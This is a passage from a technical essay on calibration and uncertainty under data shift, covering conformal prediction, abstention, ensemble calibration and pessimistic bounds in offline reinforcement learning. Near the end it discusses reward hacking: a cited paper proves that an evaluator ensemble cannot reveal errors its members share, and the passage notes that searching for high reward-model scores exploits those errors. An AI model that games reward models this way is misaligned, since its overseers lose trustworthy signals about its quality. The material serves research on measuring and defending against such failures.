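*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) extends the limit to data that drift gradually, so that each past case may come from a different distribution. The clinic gives each past case a weight, fixed in advance. If the cases are independent, coverage then falls by at most twice the weighted average distance between the past cases and the new one. The factor of two arises because the proof swaps an old case with the new one, which changes the data in two places.

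Suppose the clinic has equal numbers of patients from each of the past ten months, and the base rate has risen by one percentage point a month. With equal weights, the average distance is 0.055, so coverage of 95% could fall to 84%. If the clinic gives each month half the weight of the month after it, the average distance is about 0.02 and coverage is at least 91%. But fewer patients then effectively determine the sets, which makes them less stable. If nothing has changed, the weighted sets keep their 95% coverage.

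Barber and colleagues tested such weights on records of Australian electricity use, with a coverage target of 90%. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with a distance that compares only how often the scores fall below each threshold. This distance is often much smaller than total variation, so the guaranteed coverage is higher.

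### Repair by reweighting

If the clinic knows how its patients have changed, it can reweight its old records to match the new patients. In the epidemic, ill patients are four times as common as before and well patients 0.84 times as common, so the clinic weights past cases by these factors and recalculates the 95th percentile of their scores. The threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.97, so the prediction set now includes illness for everyone with a forecast of 0.03 or more, and coverage is 98%.

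Reweighting reduces the clinic's losses under the max-min rule from about 123,900 to about 42,500. With the old sets, the clinic would discharge 9,032 patients, of whom 1,200 are ill. With the new sets, it would discharge only the 4,368 patients at 0.01.

When the mix of patients changes, each old record is weighted by the ratio w(x). Barber and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires this ratio to be known exactly or approximated well. That is difficult when patients have many recorded characteristics. The ratio can be learned from unlabelled records of old and new patients, but reweighting can't help with a type of patient missing from the old records, because there are no records of that type to weight. If the old records include only three patients of a type that makes up 30% of the new mix, the repaired sets depend heavily on those three patients' outcomes.

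Reweighting for a change in the patient mix assumes that patients with the same characteristics still have the same risk. Reweighting for a change in the base rate assumes instead that each symptom is as common as before, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. A clinic that chooses the wrong correction can make its guarantee worse.

### What unlabelled data can't rule out

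The new patients' forecasts can't tell the clinic which assumption is right. In the epidemic, 4,368 patients had a forecast of 0.01, 2,811 had 0.03, 1,853 had 0.10 and 968 had 0.50. A change in the mix could produce exactly the same numbers, and even the same combinations of symptoms, while every forecast remained correct:

| Explanation | Patients who are ill | Loss if the clinic uses the old forecasts | Loss if it keeps everyone |
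|---|---|---|---|
| The mix changed | About 800 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| The base rate changed | 2,000 | 67,300 | 40,000 |

The best decision differs between the two rows, and more unlabelled records would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same records. The relation between evidence and outcome can also change while the symptoms stay as common as before, in which case the forecasts would still look normal.

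A credal set can prepare the clinic for changes it can't rule out, but it protects the clinic only while the set contains the new true probability. The five models' range of 0.01 to 0.10 doesn't include the patient's new risk of 0.13. The clinic could instead allow for any base rate from 5% to 20%, which gives a range of 0.03 to 0.13 for a forecast of 0.03. The clinic would then keep everyone, even in an ordinary season, when that costs 40,000 instead of 22,000. A base rate of 30% would still fall outside this wider set.

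Lower confidence bounds have a different weakness. Their margin allows only for chance in past data, so it shrinks as more of those data are collected, even if the true value has since changed. In the example with one well-tested drug, the margin was 0.13 for the drug that 400 patients had taken and 1.28 for each drug that four had taken. If every drug then becomes less effective by 0.3, the bound for the well-tested drug is too high more than 99.9% of the time, and the bound for each of the others about 2% of the time.

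### What feedback makes possible

If the clinic learns whether each patient was ill before forecasting for the next one, it can get guarantees that hold however the data change. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows her method.

To stay calibrated against an opponent who chooses the outcomes, a forecaster has to randomise. If she doesn't, he can make the patient ill whenever her forecast is below 0.5 and well whenever it is not. In a simple version of the method, she forecasts in whole percentages and keeps a record for each. If patients at 0.03 have been ill more than 3% of the time and those at 0.04 less than 4%, she chooses between these two forecasts at random. The opponent must settle the outcome before he sees which one she drew. An ill patient worsens the record at 0.03 if she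 drew 0.03, but improves the record at 0.04 if she drew 0.04. With the right odds, these effects cancel on average. There is always either a forecast with an accurate record or a neighbouring pair with this pattern, because patients at 0 can't be ill less often than forecast and patients at 1 can't be ill more often.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Barber and colleagues credit to Gibbs and Candès (2021), does the same for coverage. The method adjusts the miss rate a that it uses to build the next prediction set:

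next a = a + γ × (0.05 − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set failed to contain the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step such as 0.01. A miss lowers a by 0.0095, which makes the next set larger, while a success raises it by 0.0005. If a falls below 0, the set includes every outcome and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. So a always stays between about 0 and 1. Adding up the adjustments over T patients gives

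average miss rate − 0.05 = (first a − last a) / (γT).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the outcomes are. With γ = 0.01 and an initial a of 0.05, the miss rate after 10,000 patients is within one percentage point of 5%. After 100 patients, the formula guarantees only a miss rate of at most about 11%.

Neither long-run calibration nor adaptive conformal inference guarantees anything about the next patient. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100,000 patients a 3% probability of illness, and the last 100 were all ill. If 3% of the earlier patients were ill, the overall frequency rises only to about 3.1%, so her long-run record still looks almost perfect. Adaptive conformal inference reacts faster, but its prediction sets can still exclude the true outcome for six patients in a row before they widen to include every outcome.

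Feedback also has a drawback, because the clinic has to make mistakes before it can learn from them. If the true risk for patients with a forecast of 0.03 has risen to 0.13, about six of the next 50 such patients would be ill on average, instead of one or two. If the risk were still 0.03, five or more would be ill less than 2% of the time, so the clinic would probably notice the change. By then it might have sent six ill patients home. It can recover from that if the loss from each is 100, but if a single error is irreversible, there may be no later cases in which to correct the average.

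### Declining to answer when the evidence changes

A system without feedback can still decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) observes that such methods use a confidence score chosen on data that resemble the data in use. Several experiments from 2026 tested what happens when the data differ.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. He first gave the model 15 to 18 frames from each video and then only six. It answered when its stated confidence was at least 0.71:

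| Frames | Error if it answers everything | Share answered at the threshold | Error among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

The threshold worked here, since the model answered less often and its error rate stayed the same. Calibrated confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and accuracy fell by only about four points when two-thirds of the frames were removed. Average stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80, which Ortiz calls a failure of confidence because the drop is so small. His other test supports him better. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability it gave its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

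Confidence was a less reliable guide when the data degraded further. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of 16 image models, using four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, and almost every model became overconfident. Declining to classify the 10% of images with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the remaining clean images, but this gain fell to about zero as image quality worsened.

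Low accuracy explains part of that fall. At 15% accuracy, even a perfect choice of which 10% of cases to decline would add less than two points. But the models' confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Lehmann and colleagues measured how far the models' ranking of cases by confidence fell short of an ideal ranking, and this shortfall rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud.

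The choice of confidence score can matter as much as the threshold. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds for two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. On labelled data, they chose each threshold so that, with 90% confidence, no more than 10% of the answers given would be wrong. They then tested nine changed settings, such as unfamiliar topics, new base rates and reworded options, with three training runs each. The error rate exceeded 10% in this many of the 27 tests:

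| Confidence score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 | 5 |
| Score trained to predict errors | 5 | 3 |

The trained score also used the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones, which probably helped it compare questions of different kinds. Its advantage didn't come simply from declining more often, since on the larger model both scores led to answers in about 56% of cases. But when Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, the larger model with the trained score still answered 83% of the time. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes that the labelled data don't represent.

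A sensible confidence score can become misleading when the data drift over time. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, predicted film ratings from earlier ones and declined the cases with the least data about the user or the film. For new users, declining 25% of cases reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. For ratings made at later dates, declining 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but declining 25% raised it to 1.035. Plentiful data about a user's old tastes doesn't show whether those tastes have changed. Declining the cases on which five models disagreed most worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

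A system can also assign high uncertainty to everything. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* tests a classifier that identifies hand gestures from muscle signals. On people recorded with different equipment, its average uncertainty was about 0.92 out of 1 for every person, and declining half the cases raised accuracy by only 2.6 points. Other results are more encouraging. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), which covers long factual answers, thresholds chosen on one set of prompts kept the error rate broadly near its target on another set. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that declining uncertain cases improved the remaining predictions, both when the way images were acquired had changed and when it had not.

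The share of cases that a system declines can itself serve as an alarm. *The dashboard says “perfect”*, an audit of software that detects attacks on computer networks, trained detectors on one year's traffic and tested them on another's. The detectors answered only when their prediction set contained exactly one label. Sets with a nominal coverage of 90% had these results:

| Training and test years | Actual coverage | Cases declined | Accuracy on the rest |
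|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, then 2018 | 15% | 84% | 98% |
| 2018, then 2017 | 26% | 54% | 42% |

The share of cases the model declined to answer rose sharply in all twelve trials, and an operator could have seen this without knowing any true labels. But the operator could not have determined from that rise whether the remaining answers were 98% or 42% accurate.

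## Does averaging an ensemble keep probabilities calibrated when the data change?

The clinic's forecast of 0.03 is the average of five models' forecasts. Many developers average forecasts because they hope the models' individual errors will cancel out, on new data as well as old.

Developers can make the models in an ensemble differ by training each on a different random sample of the records or by giving each a different architecture (internal design). In a deep ensemble, the usual kind for neural networks, all the models have the same architecture and training data, and differ only because each starts from different random weights and goes through the records in a different order.

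How much uncertainty an ensemble's disagreement can reveal depends on why its models differ. In the earlier example of 300 similar patients, 9 of them ill, the records were consistent with a risk from about 0.015 to 0.053. Five simple models trained on all 300 patients from different starting weights might still each give about 0.03. Models trained on different samples of those patients would disagree more.

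### Average uncertainty and disagreement

One measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), which is the Brier penalty that a forecaster expects if she believes the probability is p. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, divide an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and their disagreement. For two outcomes, their formula amounts to

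P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) over the members + variance of p across the members,

where P is the average forecast. For the five forecasts of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, this gives

0.0291 = 0.0279 + 0.0012.

Disagreement among the forecasts makes up only 4% of the uncertainty about this patient, even though the highest is ten times the lowest. If the clinic measured uncertainty by entropy, which is also common, the share would be 12%.

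### When the spread matters

A single decision based on expected utility depends only on the average forecast, so the clinic discharges the patient, with an expected loss of 3, no matter how much the models disagree.

The spread does matter if the clinic can find out which model is right before it decides. Suppose each model is equally likely to be right about this patient, and a blood test would show which one is. If one of the first four is right, the clinic discharges the patient at an expected loss of 1, 1, 1 or 2. If the fifth is right, the clinic keeps the patient at a loss of 4. The average is 1.8 instead of 3, so the test reduces the expected loss by 1.2. If all five models had given 0.03, the test would not reduce it at all. A test that showed whether the patient was ill would reduce it by 2.88 in both cases.

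The spread also matters when the same error affects many patients. Suppose 1,000 patients all have these five forecasts. If their risks are independent, at 0.03 each, about 30 patients are ill. If instead one model, chosen at random, is right about all of them, there is a 0.2 probability that it is the fifth model and about 100 patients are ill.

| | Independent risks | One model right about everyone |
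|---|---|---|
| Average number of ill patients | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 36 |
| Chance that more than 50 are ill | Under 0.1% | 20% |
| Average loss from discharging everyone | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The same division of uncertainty explains the difference. When one model is right about every patient, the variance of the total is 1,000 × 0.0279 + 1,000² × 0.00124, or about 1,270. The second term, which comes from disagreement between the models, grows with the square of the number of patients, so its share of the variance rises from 4% for one patient to 98% for a thousand.

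A clinic that minimises average loss would discharge everyone in both cases, because the average loss is below the 4,000 from keeping them all. But a hospital with 50 emergency beds would run out of them one time in five if the errors were shared. Someone who follows Buchak's rule, with the same attitude to risk as before, would discharge all 1,000 patients if their risks are independent, since her formula puts the loss at about 3,300. She would keep them all if one model is right about everyone, since the loss from discharging them is then about 4,600.

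Calibration doesn't distinguish these cases. If many such groups arrive over the years, and a different model may be right each time, 3% of patients are ill in the long run in both cases. The forecast of 0.03 is calibrated, but the clinic can't calculate the risk of a very bad total from it alone.

Shared errors also make calibration harder to check. The earlier estimate that about 1,100 patients would be enough assumed that they fell ill independently. If one model is right about everyone in a given season, that season's records will show a frequency near 1%, 2% or 10%, however many patients they include. The clinic would need records from many seasons to confirm the average of 3%.

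Shared errors do have one advantage: the clinic can use the first patients' outcomes to learn about the rest. Suppose it discharges 100 of the 1,000, waits for the outcomes, and keeps the other 900 only if at least five of the 100 were ill. Its average loss falls from 3,000 to about 2,000. This works only if the outcomes are known before the clinic must decide about the others.

### Averaging lowers confidence

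A forecaster is overconfident, in one useful sense, if her actual Brier penalty is higher on average than the penalty she expects from her own probabilities. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that averaging forecasts affects both sides of this comparison. The expected penalty of the average forecast is higher than that of its members by the amount of their disagreement, as in the formula above. Its actual penalty is lower than theirs by the same amount. Together, these two facts give

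overconfidence of the average = average overconfidence of the members − 2 × average disagreement.

If the members are neither overconfident nor underconfident, their average is therefore underconfident whenever they disagree.

For example, suppose half the patients on a specialist ward have an illness. Two models each use a different sign of it. Each sign is right for 80% of patients, and the signs err independently. A calibrated model gives a probability of illness of 0.80 when its sign points to illness and 0.20 when it doesn't. An overconfident model gives 0.94 and 0.06.

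| What the two signs show | Frequency of illness | Average of two calibrated models | Average of two overconfident models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to illness | 94% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| They conflict | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both point to health | 6% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The average of the calibrated models is underconfident, because two signs that agree are stronger evidence than either alone, and an average can't be more extreme than both of its members. The overconfident models' probabilities happen to be too extreme by just enough to offset this, so their average is calibrated.

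If both models examined the same sign, they would never disagree, so averaging would change nothing. The overconfident pair would still give 0.94 when the frequency was 80%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, likewise reports that averaging can correct human experts' overconfidence, but may not if their views are too similar.

According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Hora proved in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated density forecasts (forecasts of a continuous quantity) is never calibrated. Krüger's result similarly implies that the clinic's models are overconfident on average, because they disagree and their average forecast is calibrated.

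### What a change in the data does

The formula for overconfidence holds for any data. If new data make the members more overconfident, their disagreement must rise by half as much as their overconfidence for the average to stay as well calibrated as before by this measure, and nothing guarantees that it will.

Suppose new equipment on the ward makes each sign right for only two-thirds of patients. The signs now conflict in 44% of cases instead of 32%. When both signs point to illness, 80% of patients are now ill, but the average of the two overconfident models is still 0.94, so this average, which was calibrated on the old data, is now overconfident. The average of the other two models, which was underconfident before, is 0.80 and now matches the frequency exactly.

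The models may not disagree more when the data change. If a new strain causes no fever and all five of the clinic's models rely on fever, they may all give a patient with that strain a probability of 0.01. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, note that models can fail together after a shift, and that a simple average then has the same errors. Their method chooses the weights in the average to limit how fast the loss can grow as the mix of labels moves away from the original one. In their tests, this worked better than several standard methods, especially under severe shift. But when all the models give the same forecast, as in the fever example, changing the weights doesn't change the average.

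Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's networks warns that the data have changed, beyond what each network's own uncertainty shows. They trained ensembles of five networks on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on the original kind of image and on shifted versions. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images, but when the comparison was limited to images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, they disagreed about as much on the original kind as on the shifted versions. Disagreement rose because each network had become less certain, which a single network would also have shown.

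This is a problem for the common practice of treating disagreement among members as epistemic uncertainty and their average uncertainty as aleatoric. If disagreement measured a lack of relevant data, it should be higher on unfamiliar images even when the members' average uncertainty is the same. Disagreement can still help rank cases, as it did for Doku's film ratings.

### Benchmarks under shift

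The best-known comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). Its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used images distorted in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. It compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods, including temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make all its probabilities more or less confident. Developers choose the constant using held-out data from before the shift.

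All the methods became less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under heavier distortion. Ensembles had the lowest error there, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On heavily rotated or displaced handwritten digits, however, a method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights did better than ensembles.

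A deep ensemble can outperform the alternatives and still be badly calibrated on distorted data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four methods on CIFAR-10, and a deep ensemble comes first in every test. On clean images, its accuracy is 95.2% and its expected calibration error is 0.007. At the highest level of distortion, its accuracy falls to 57.5% and its calibration error rises to 0.206. The paper also tests BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. These members make nearly the same predictions, even on distorted images, and BatchEnsemble is only slightly better calibrated than a single network.

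Artificial distortions may not represent the changes a clinic encounters. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new scanners for mammograms and different staining of tissue samples. The researchers trained 420 models and formed each ensemble from three drawn at random. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both old and new data, with every calibration method tested.

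They also found that temperature scaling each model before averaging consistently gave a lower error on shifted data than scaling only the average. Scaling only the average gave a lower error on unshifted data in five of the eight tasks. A possible reason, illustrated by the ward example, is that averaging calibrated models produces forecasts that are too cautious for the old data. This caution offsets some of the overconfidence that appears when the signs become less reliable, and calibrating the average removes that caution. A clinic that expects its patients to change might therefore accept a slightly underconfident average, although this would lead to some worse decisions if nothing changed.

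Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data was the most effective way to improve a single model's calibration under shift, but it often made an ensemble's calibration worse. Adding these pictures and averaging both tend to lower confidence, so using them together may lower it too far. Starting from a large pre-trained model helped more consistently, and ensembles of such models had the best calibration overall.

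To test any correction fairly, researchers have to set it before the new data arrive. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tests an ensemble of five networks this way. The researchers set the networks' weights, their calibration and the thresholds for declining to answer on one collection of ultrasound images, then applied them unchanged to another.

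Lehmann and colleagues did the same with satellite and aerial images, and the corrections did little to help. At the middle level of cloud, temperature scaling raised the average calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pre-trained on such images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for models pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The scaling constant suited clean images, and the method does not adjust it for cloud.

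Their ensembles helped somewhat at the middle level of cloud, but not reliably. For one satellite model, Prithvi-v2-300, the changes in calibration error compared with a single classifier were:

| Level of cloud | Change in error with an ensemble |
|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.009 |
| Middle | −0.026 |
| Highest | +0.027 |

These ensembles are a weak test of averaging because all five members used the same fixed image model and differed only in a simple final layer. If the image model's output doesn't reflect the cloud, none of the final layers can respond to it. Training such a layer also has essentially one best solution, so different starting weights should lead to similar results.

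Averaging may not have caused the increase at the highest level. An average's confidence in its chosen label can't exceed its members' average confidence in theirs, so averaging shouldn't make overconfident models more overconfident unless accuracy falls. Lehmann and colleagues also trained the ensemble members with a different optimisation method from the one they used for the single classifier, which could account for the increase.

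A Gaussian process, which learns a distribution over possible functions, worked better under heavy cloud. It roughly halved the calibration error there, but raised it from about 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images. The comparison of scaling before and after averaging showed the same trade-off between calibration on the new data and on the old.

### Would one larger model do as well?

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many parameters as one of them, so its advantage might come from size alone. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single network four times as wide. The ensemble and the wide network had almost the same Brier score on both ordinary and shifted photographs. Their improvements over a single small network were also correlated across images, at 0.81 for ordinary photographs and 0.76 for shifted ones.

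More generally, they found that ensembles did no better on shifted data than single models that performed equally well on the original data. This held for accuracy, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. They couldn't test it for the usual expected calibration error, because a single model's calibration error on the original data hardly predicted its calibration error after a shift.

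Ovadia and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. Doubling the number of filters in their networks didn't improve calibration under medium or heavy distortion. But Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that performed as well on the original data, and doubling a network's filters doesn't necessarily produce such a model. They acknowledge that a matching single model isn't always easy to train, and that an ensemble remains a reliable, if computationally demanding, way to improve on an existing network.

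*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this equivalence for a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier features are random. If each network has more features than there are training cases, the average of infinitely many such networks gives exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The variance among the members measures how much the predictions of a network of ordinary size typically differ from those of the infinitely wide network. This variance corresponds to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features.

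Their proof covers predictions of numbers with little or no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), so it applies only loosely to the clinic's five models. Still, it casts doubt on the step in the 1,000-patient example that treated the five forecasts as five possible truths, each with probability 0.2. If the models differ mainly because of their random starting weights, the spread from 0.01 to 0.10 may show only how much small networks vary around a large network's forecast, which may also be wrong.

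The clinic can get better evidence of shared errors from its own past totals. For groups of 1,000 patients with a forecast of 0.03, independent errors would make the number of ill patients vary by about 5 between seasons. If the number has varied by 30 or 40, the patients' risks have been rising and falling together, whether or not the five models disagreed.

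## Is an ensemble's most pessimistic estimate a valid bound when the data change?

Developers also use ensembles to put a lower bound on how good an option is, usually by one of two rules. The lowest-member rule takes the lowest of the members' estimates. The spread rule takes the average of the estimates and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation.

The lowest of the five models' values for discharging the clinic's patient is −10. Their average is −3 and their spread is 3.5, so the average minus one spread is −6.5. Both −10 and −6.5 are below −4, the value of keeping the patient, so the clinic keeps the patient under either rule.

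The lowest-member rule gives a valid bound only if at least one member's estimate is no higher than the true value. The spread rule gives a valid bound only if the average exceeds the true value by no more than the amount subtracted.

Both conditions usually hold if the members' errors are independent. Five independent members, each equally likely to err high or low, all overrate an option 1 time in 32, or about 3%. If their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the average minus 1 is too high about 1% of the time. The clinic has to estimate the spread from the same five numbers, which raises that rate to about 6%.

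These rates apply to an option that the clinic picks in advance. If it uses the lowest-member rule to choose among ten worthless drugs, with independent errors for each, the bound for the chosen drug is too high 27% of the time.

### Errors that all members share

Now suppose that every member also overrates the option by the same amount. The lowest of five independent errors is 1.16 below their average in a typical case, so the lowest estimate exceeds the true value on average once the shared error is larger than 1.16. The chance that each bound is too high rises quickly:

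| Shared error, in spreads | Lowest of five members | Average minus one spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 13% |
| 1 | 42% | 50% |
| 2 | 89% | 99% |

Adding members makes the lowest-member rule more conservative. The lowest of a hundred estimates is about 2.5 spreads below the average, so the rule allows for a larger shared error, but it also undervalues every option by that much when there is no shared error. Under the spread rule, adding members doesn't protect against a shared error larger than the margin.

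A change in the data can increase the error the models share without changing the spread of their estimates. Suppose the five models estimate an antibiotic's benefit from patients' records, and the bacterium becomes resistant. The true benefit falls by twice the spread, but the records look the same, so the models give the same five estimates. The lowest estimate is now too high 89% of the time, up from 3%.

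The spread can also be zero, as it was when all five models estimated 0.01 for a patient with the new strain that causes no fever. Subtracting any multiple of the spread then leaves the estimate unchanged.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' estimates alone can't reveal a shared error. If the estimates average 5, the true value might be 5 with no shared error, or 3 with a shared error of 2. The estimates would be the same in both cases, so the clinic needs outside evidence, such as patients' outcomes, or an extra assumption to tell the cases apart.

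Their formulas show what the spread measures. Suppose the shared error varies from option to option with variance S, and each of J members also has an independent error with variance U. Then

variance of the average's error = S + U/J

expected variance among the members = U × (J − 1)/J.

S doesn't appear in the second formula, and adding members doesn't reduce it in the first. If S and U are both 1, the error variance is 2 with one member, 1.2 with five, and still about 1 with a thousand.

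### A good average and a good bound

An ensemble's average can be calibrated even when its most pessimistic estimate isn't a valid bound. Suppose half the patients with a forecast of 0.03 have a risk of 0.01 and the other half have a risk of 0.05, and all five models give every one of them 0.03. The average is calibrated, but the average and the most pessimistic estimate both put the expected loss from discharge at 3 for everyone, when it is 5 for half of them. Evidence that averaging improves calibration after a shift therefore doesn't show that the most pessimistic estimate is a valid bound.

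Conversely, suppose the clinic adds a sixth model that gives every patient a probability of 1. The lowest-member rule now gives a valid bound for every patient, even in an epidemic, because no expected loss can exceed 100. But the clinic then keeps every patient, and the average forecast for the patient at 0.03 rises to 0.19, so the average is no longer calibrated.

Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how far an ensemble's score can overstate the quality of a selected answer, using pairs of answers whose quality they could check. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics questions, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for chance was about 0.61, so every limit was as wide as the scale allowed. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

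### Pessimistic targets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action's value includes the rewards that come after it. A value network learns to predict this value by training towards a target. The target is the immediate reward plus the network's own estimate, slightly discounted, of the value of what happens next, so errors can spread from one estimate to another. An agent with only a fixed set of records can't correct these errors by trying the actions they concern.

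Many developers trained an ensemble of value networks and gave every member the same pessimistic target, calculated from the ensemble's lowest estimate or from its average minus the spread. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that the shared target can make the final estimates optimistic.

A straight line illustrates how. Suppose each member learns values at points 1 and 2 and extends a line through them to point 3. Its value at point 3 is then twice its value at point 2 minus its value at point 1. Suppose the spread is 3 at point 1 and 1 at point 2. With a shared target, pessimism lowers the value at point 1 by 3 and the value at point 2 by 1. The value at point 3 therefore changes by

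2 × (−1) − (−3) = +1.

Lowering both known values raised the unknown one. Subtracting the ensemble's spread at point 3 may not cancel the increase, because members trained on the same targets may make similar predictions.

To remedy this, Ghasemipour and colleagues give each member its own target, based only on that member's estimates, and subtract the spread after training. In the example, each member then extends its own line. If the differences between members at the two points are independent, the spread at point 3 is √(2² × 1² + 3²), or about 3.6. Subtracting this spread always gives a value below the ensemble's average.

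Shared and independent targets provably differ in this way for infinitely wide networks. In 1,000 simulations with simple linear models, excluding runs in which training could diverge, 221 runs with shared targets had at least one optimistic estimate, which can't happen with independent targets. However, "pessimistic" means only that the estimate is below the ensemble's own average. If all members overrate an action by more than the margin between that average and the estimate, the estimate is still too high.

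The hardest benchmark tests used a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze. It learned from records of a robot that had wandered along arbitrary paths. The scores on the two large-maze tasks were:

| Method | First set of records ("play") | Second set of records ("diverse") |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, the best earlier method | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| Independent targets, 4 members | 46.8 | 58.2 |
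| Independent targets, 64 members | 72.6 | 71.4 |

Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the medium and large mazes, although their code differed from that of ensembles with independent targets by only two lines. On simpler walking and running tasks, four members that shared a target of the average estimate minus the spread did worse than a single network. Four members that shared the lowest estimate did as well as independent ones, but with 64 members their scores fell substantially on 7 of 12 tasks.

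The margin in these experiments was tuned, and the best results came from subtracting four or eight spreads. For five independent members with normal errors, 0.74 spreads would be enough for 95% confidence. The method scored well on these tasks, but the scores don't measure how often its estimates are true lower bounds.

Independent ensembles were also not enough by themselves on some tasks. When the records contained only a narrow range of behaviour, such as an expert's, Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a penalty for actions unlike those in the records. In their view, an ensemble can't predict how bad poor actions are if its training data contain none. The penalty also helped when small deviations could lead to very different results.

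Training 64 independent networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that need less computation because their members share most of their parameters, but on the mazes these failed with most settings.

### A margin set by conformal calibration

A spread of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so the right multiple is hard to know in advance. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses conformal calibration to put spreads on a common scale. His method works as follows:

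1. It sets aside 20% of the records.
2. For each of these, it measures the gap between the ensemble's value for a situation and the value implied by the reward and the next situation.
3. It finds a threshold that about 90% of these gaps do not exceed.
4. It divides the ensemble's spread in each situation by this threshold. The higher the result, the more cautious the method is in that situation.

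It can also subtract a multiple of the raw spread from the value of the next situation during training.

Upadhyay describes the threshold as a way to rescale the spread across a whole task and says it is not a guarantee for each situation. He adds that its coverage holds only at the moment of calibration, because the networks keep changing as they train.

Another reason not to treat the result as a lower bound is that the conformal guarantee concerns the gaps, and a small gap doesn't mean that a value is accurate. Suppose no situation ever brings any reward, but the ensemble gives every situation a value of 100. With Upadhyay's discount factor of 0.99, the gap is |0 + 0.99 × 100 − 100| = 1, although each value is too high by 100.

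On nine simulated movement tasks, Upadhyay's method averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, which applies the same degree of caution everywhere. ReBRAC and EDAC did better, at 89.7 and 92.9, though he estimates that EDAC needs about ten times as much memory. On the three tasks with a running robot, HalfCheetah, his method beat IQL by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. He suggests that the records for these tasks cover most situations well, which leaves little for adaptive caution to improve.

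Too large a margin sharply reduced the score on one task, in which a one-legged robot learned to hop from records of varied quality. The score was 58.1 with no margin, 47.5 after subtracting half a spread and 13.7 after subtracting one spread. On another task, with a two-legged walker, subtracting one spread reduced the score only from 82.5 to 77.4. Upadhyay therefore set the margin separately for each task, so calibration didn't remove the need for tuning.

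His evidence that calibration itself helps is weak. He reports that removing it on the hopping task reduced the score from 59.3 to 16.1, but only the run without calibration subtracted a margin, of one spread. With calibration and the same margin, the score was 13.7. These comparisons also rest on a single training run for each setting.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors matter more when someone searches for options with high scores. Developers do this in best-of-N sampling and when they train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If all the reward models overrate long answers, the search will find long answers.

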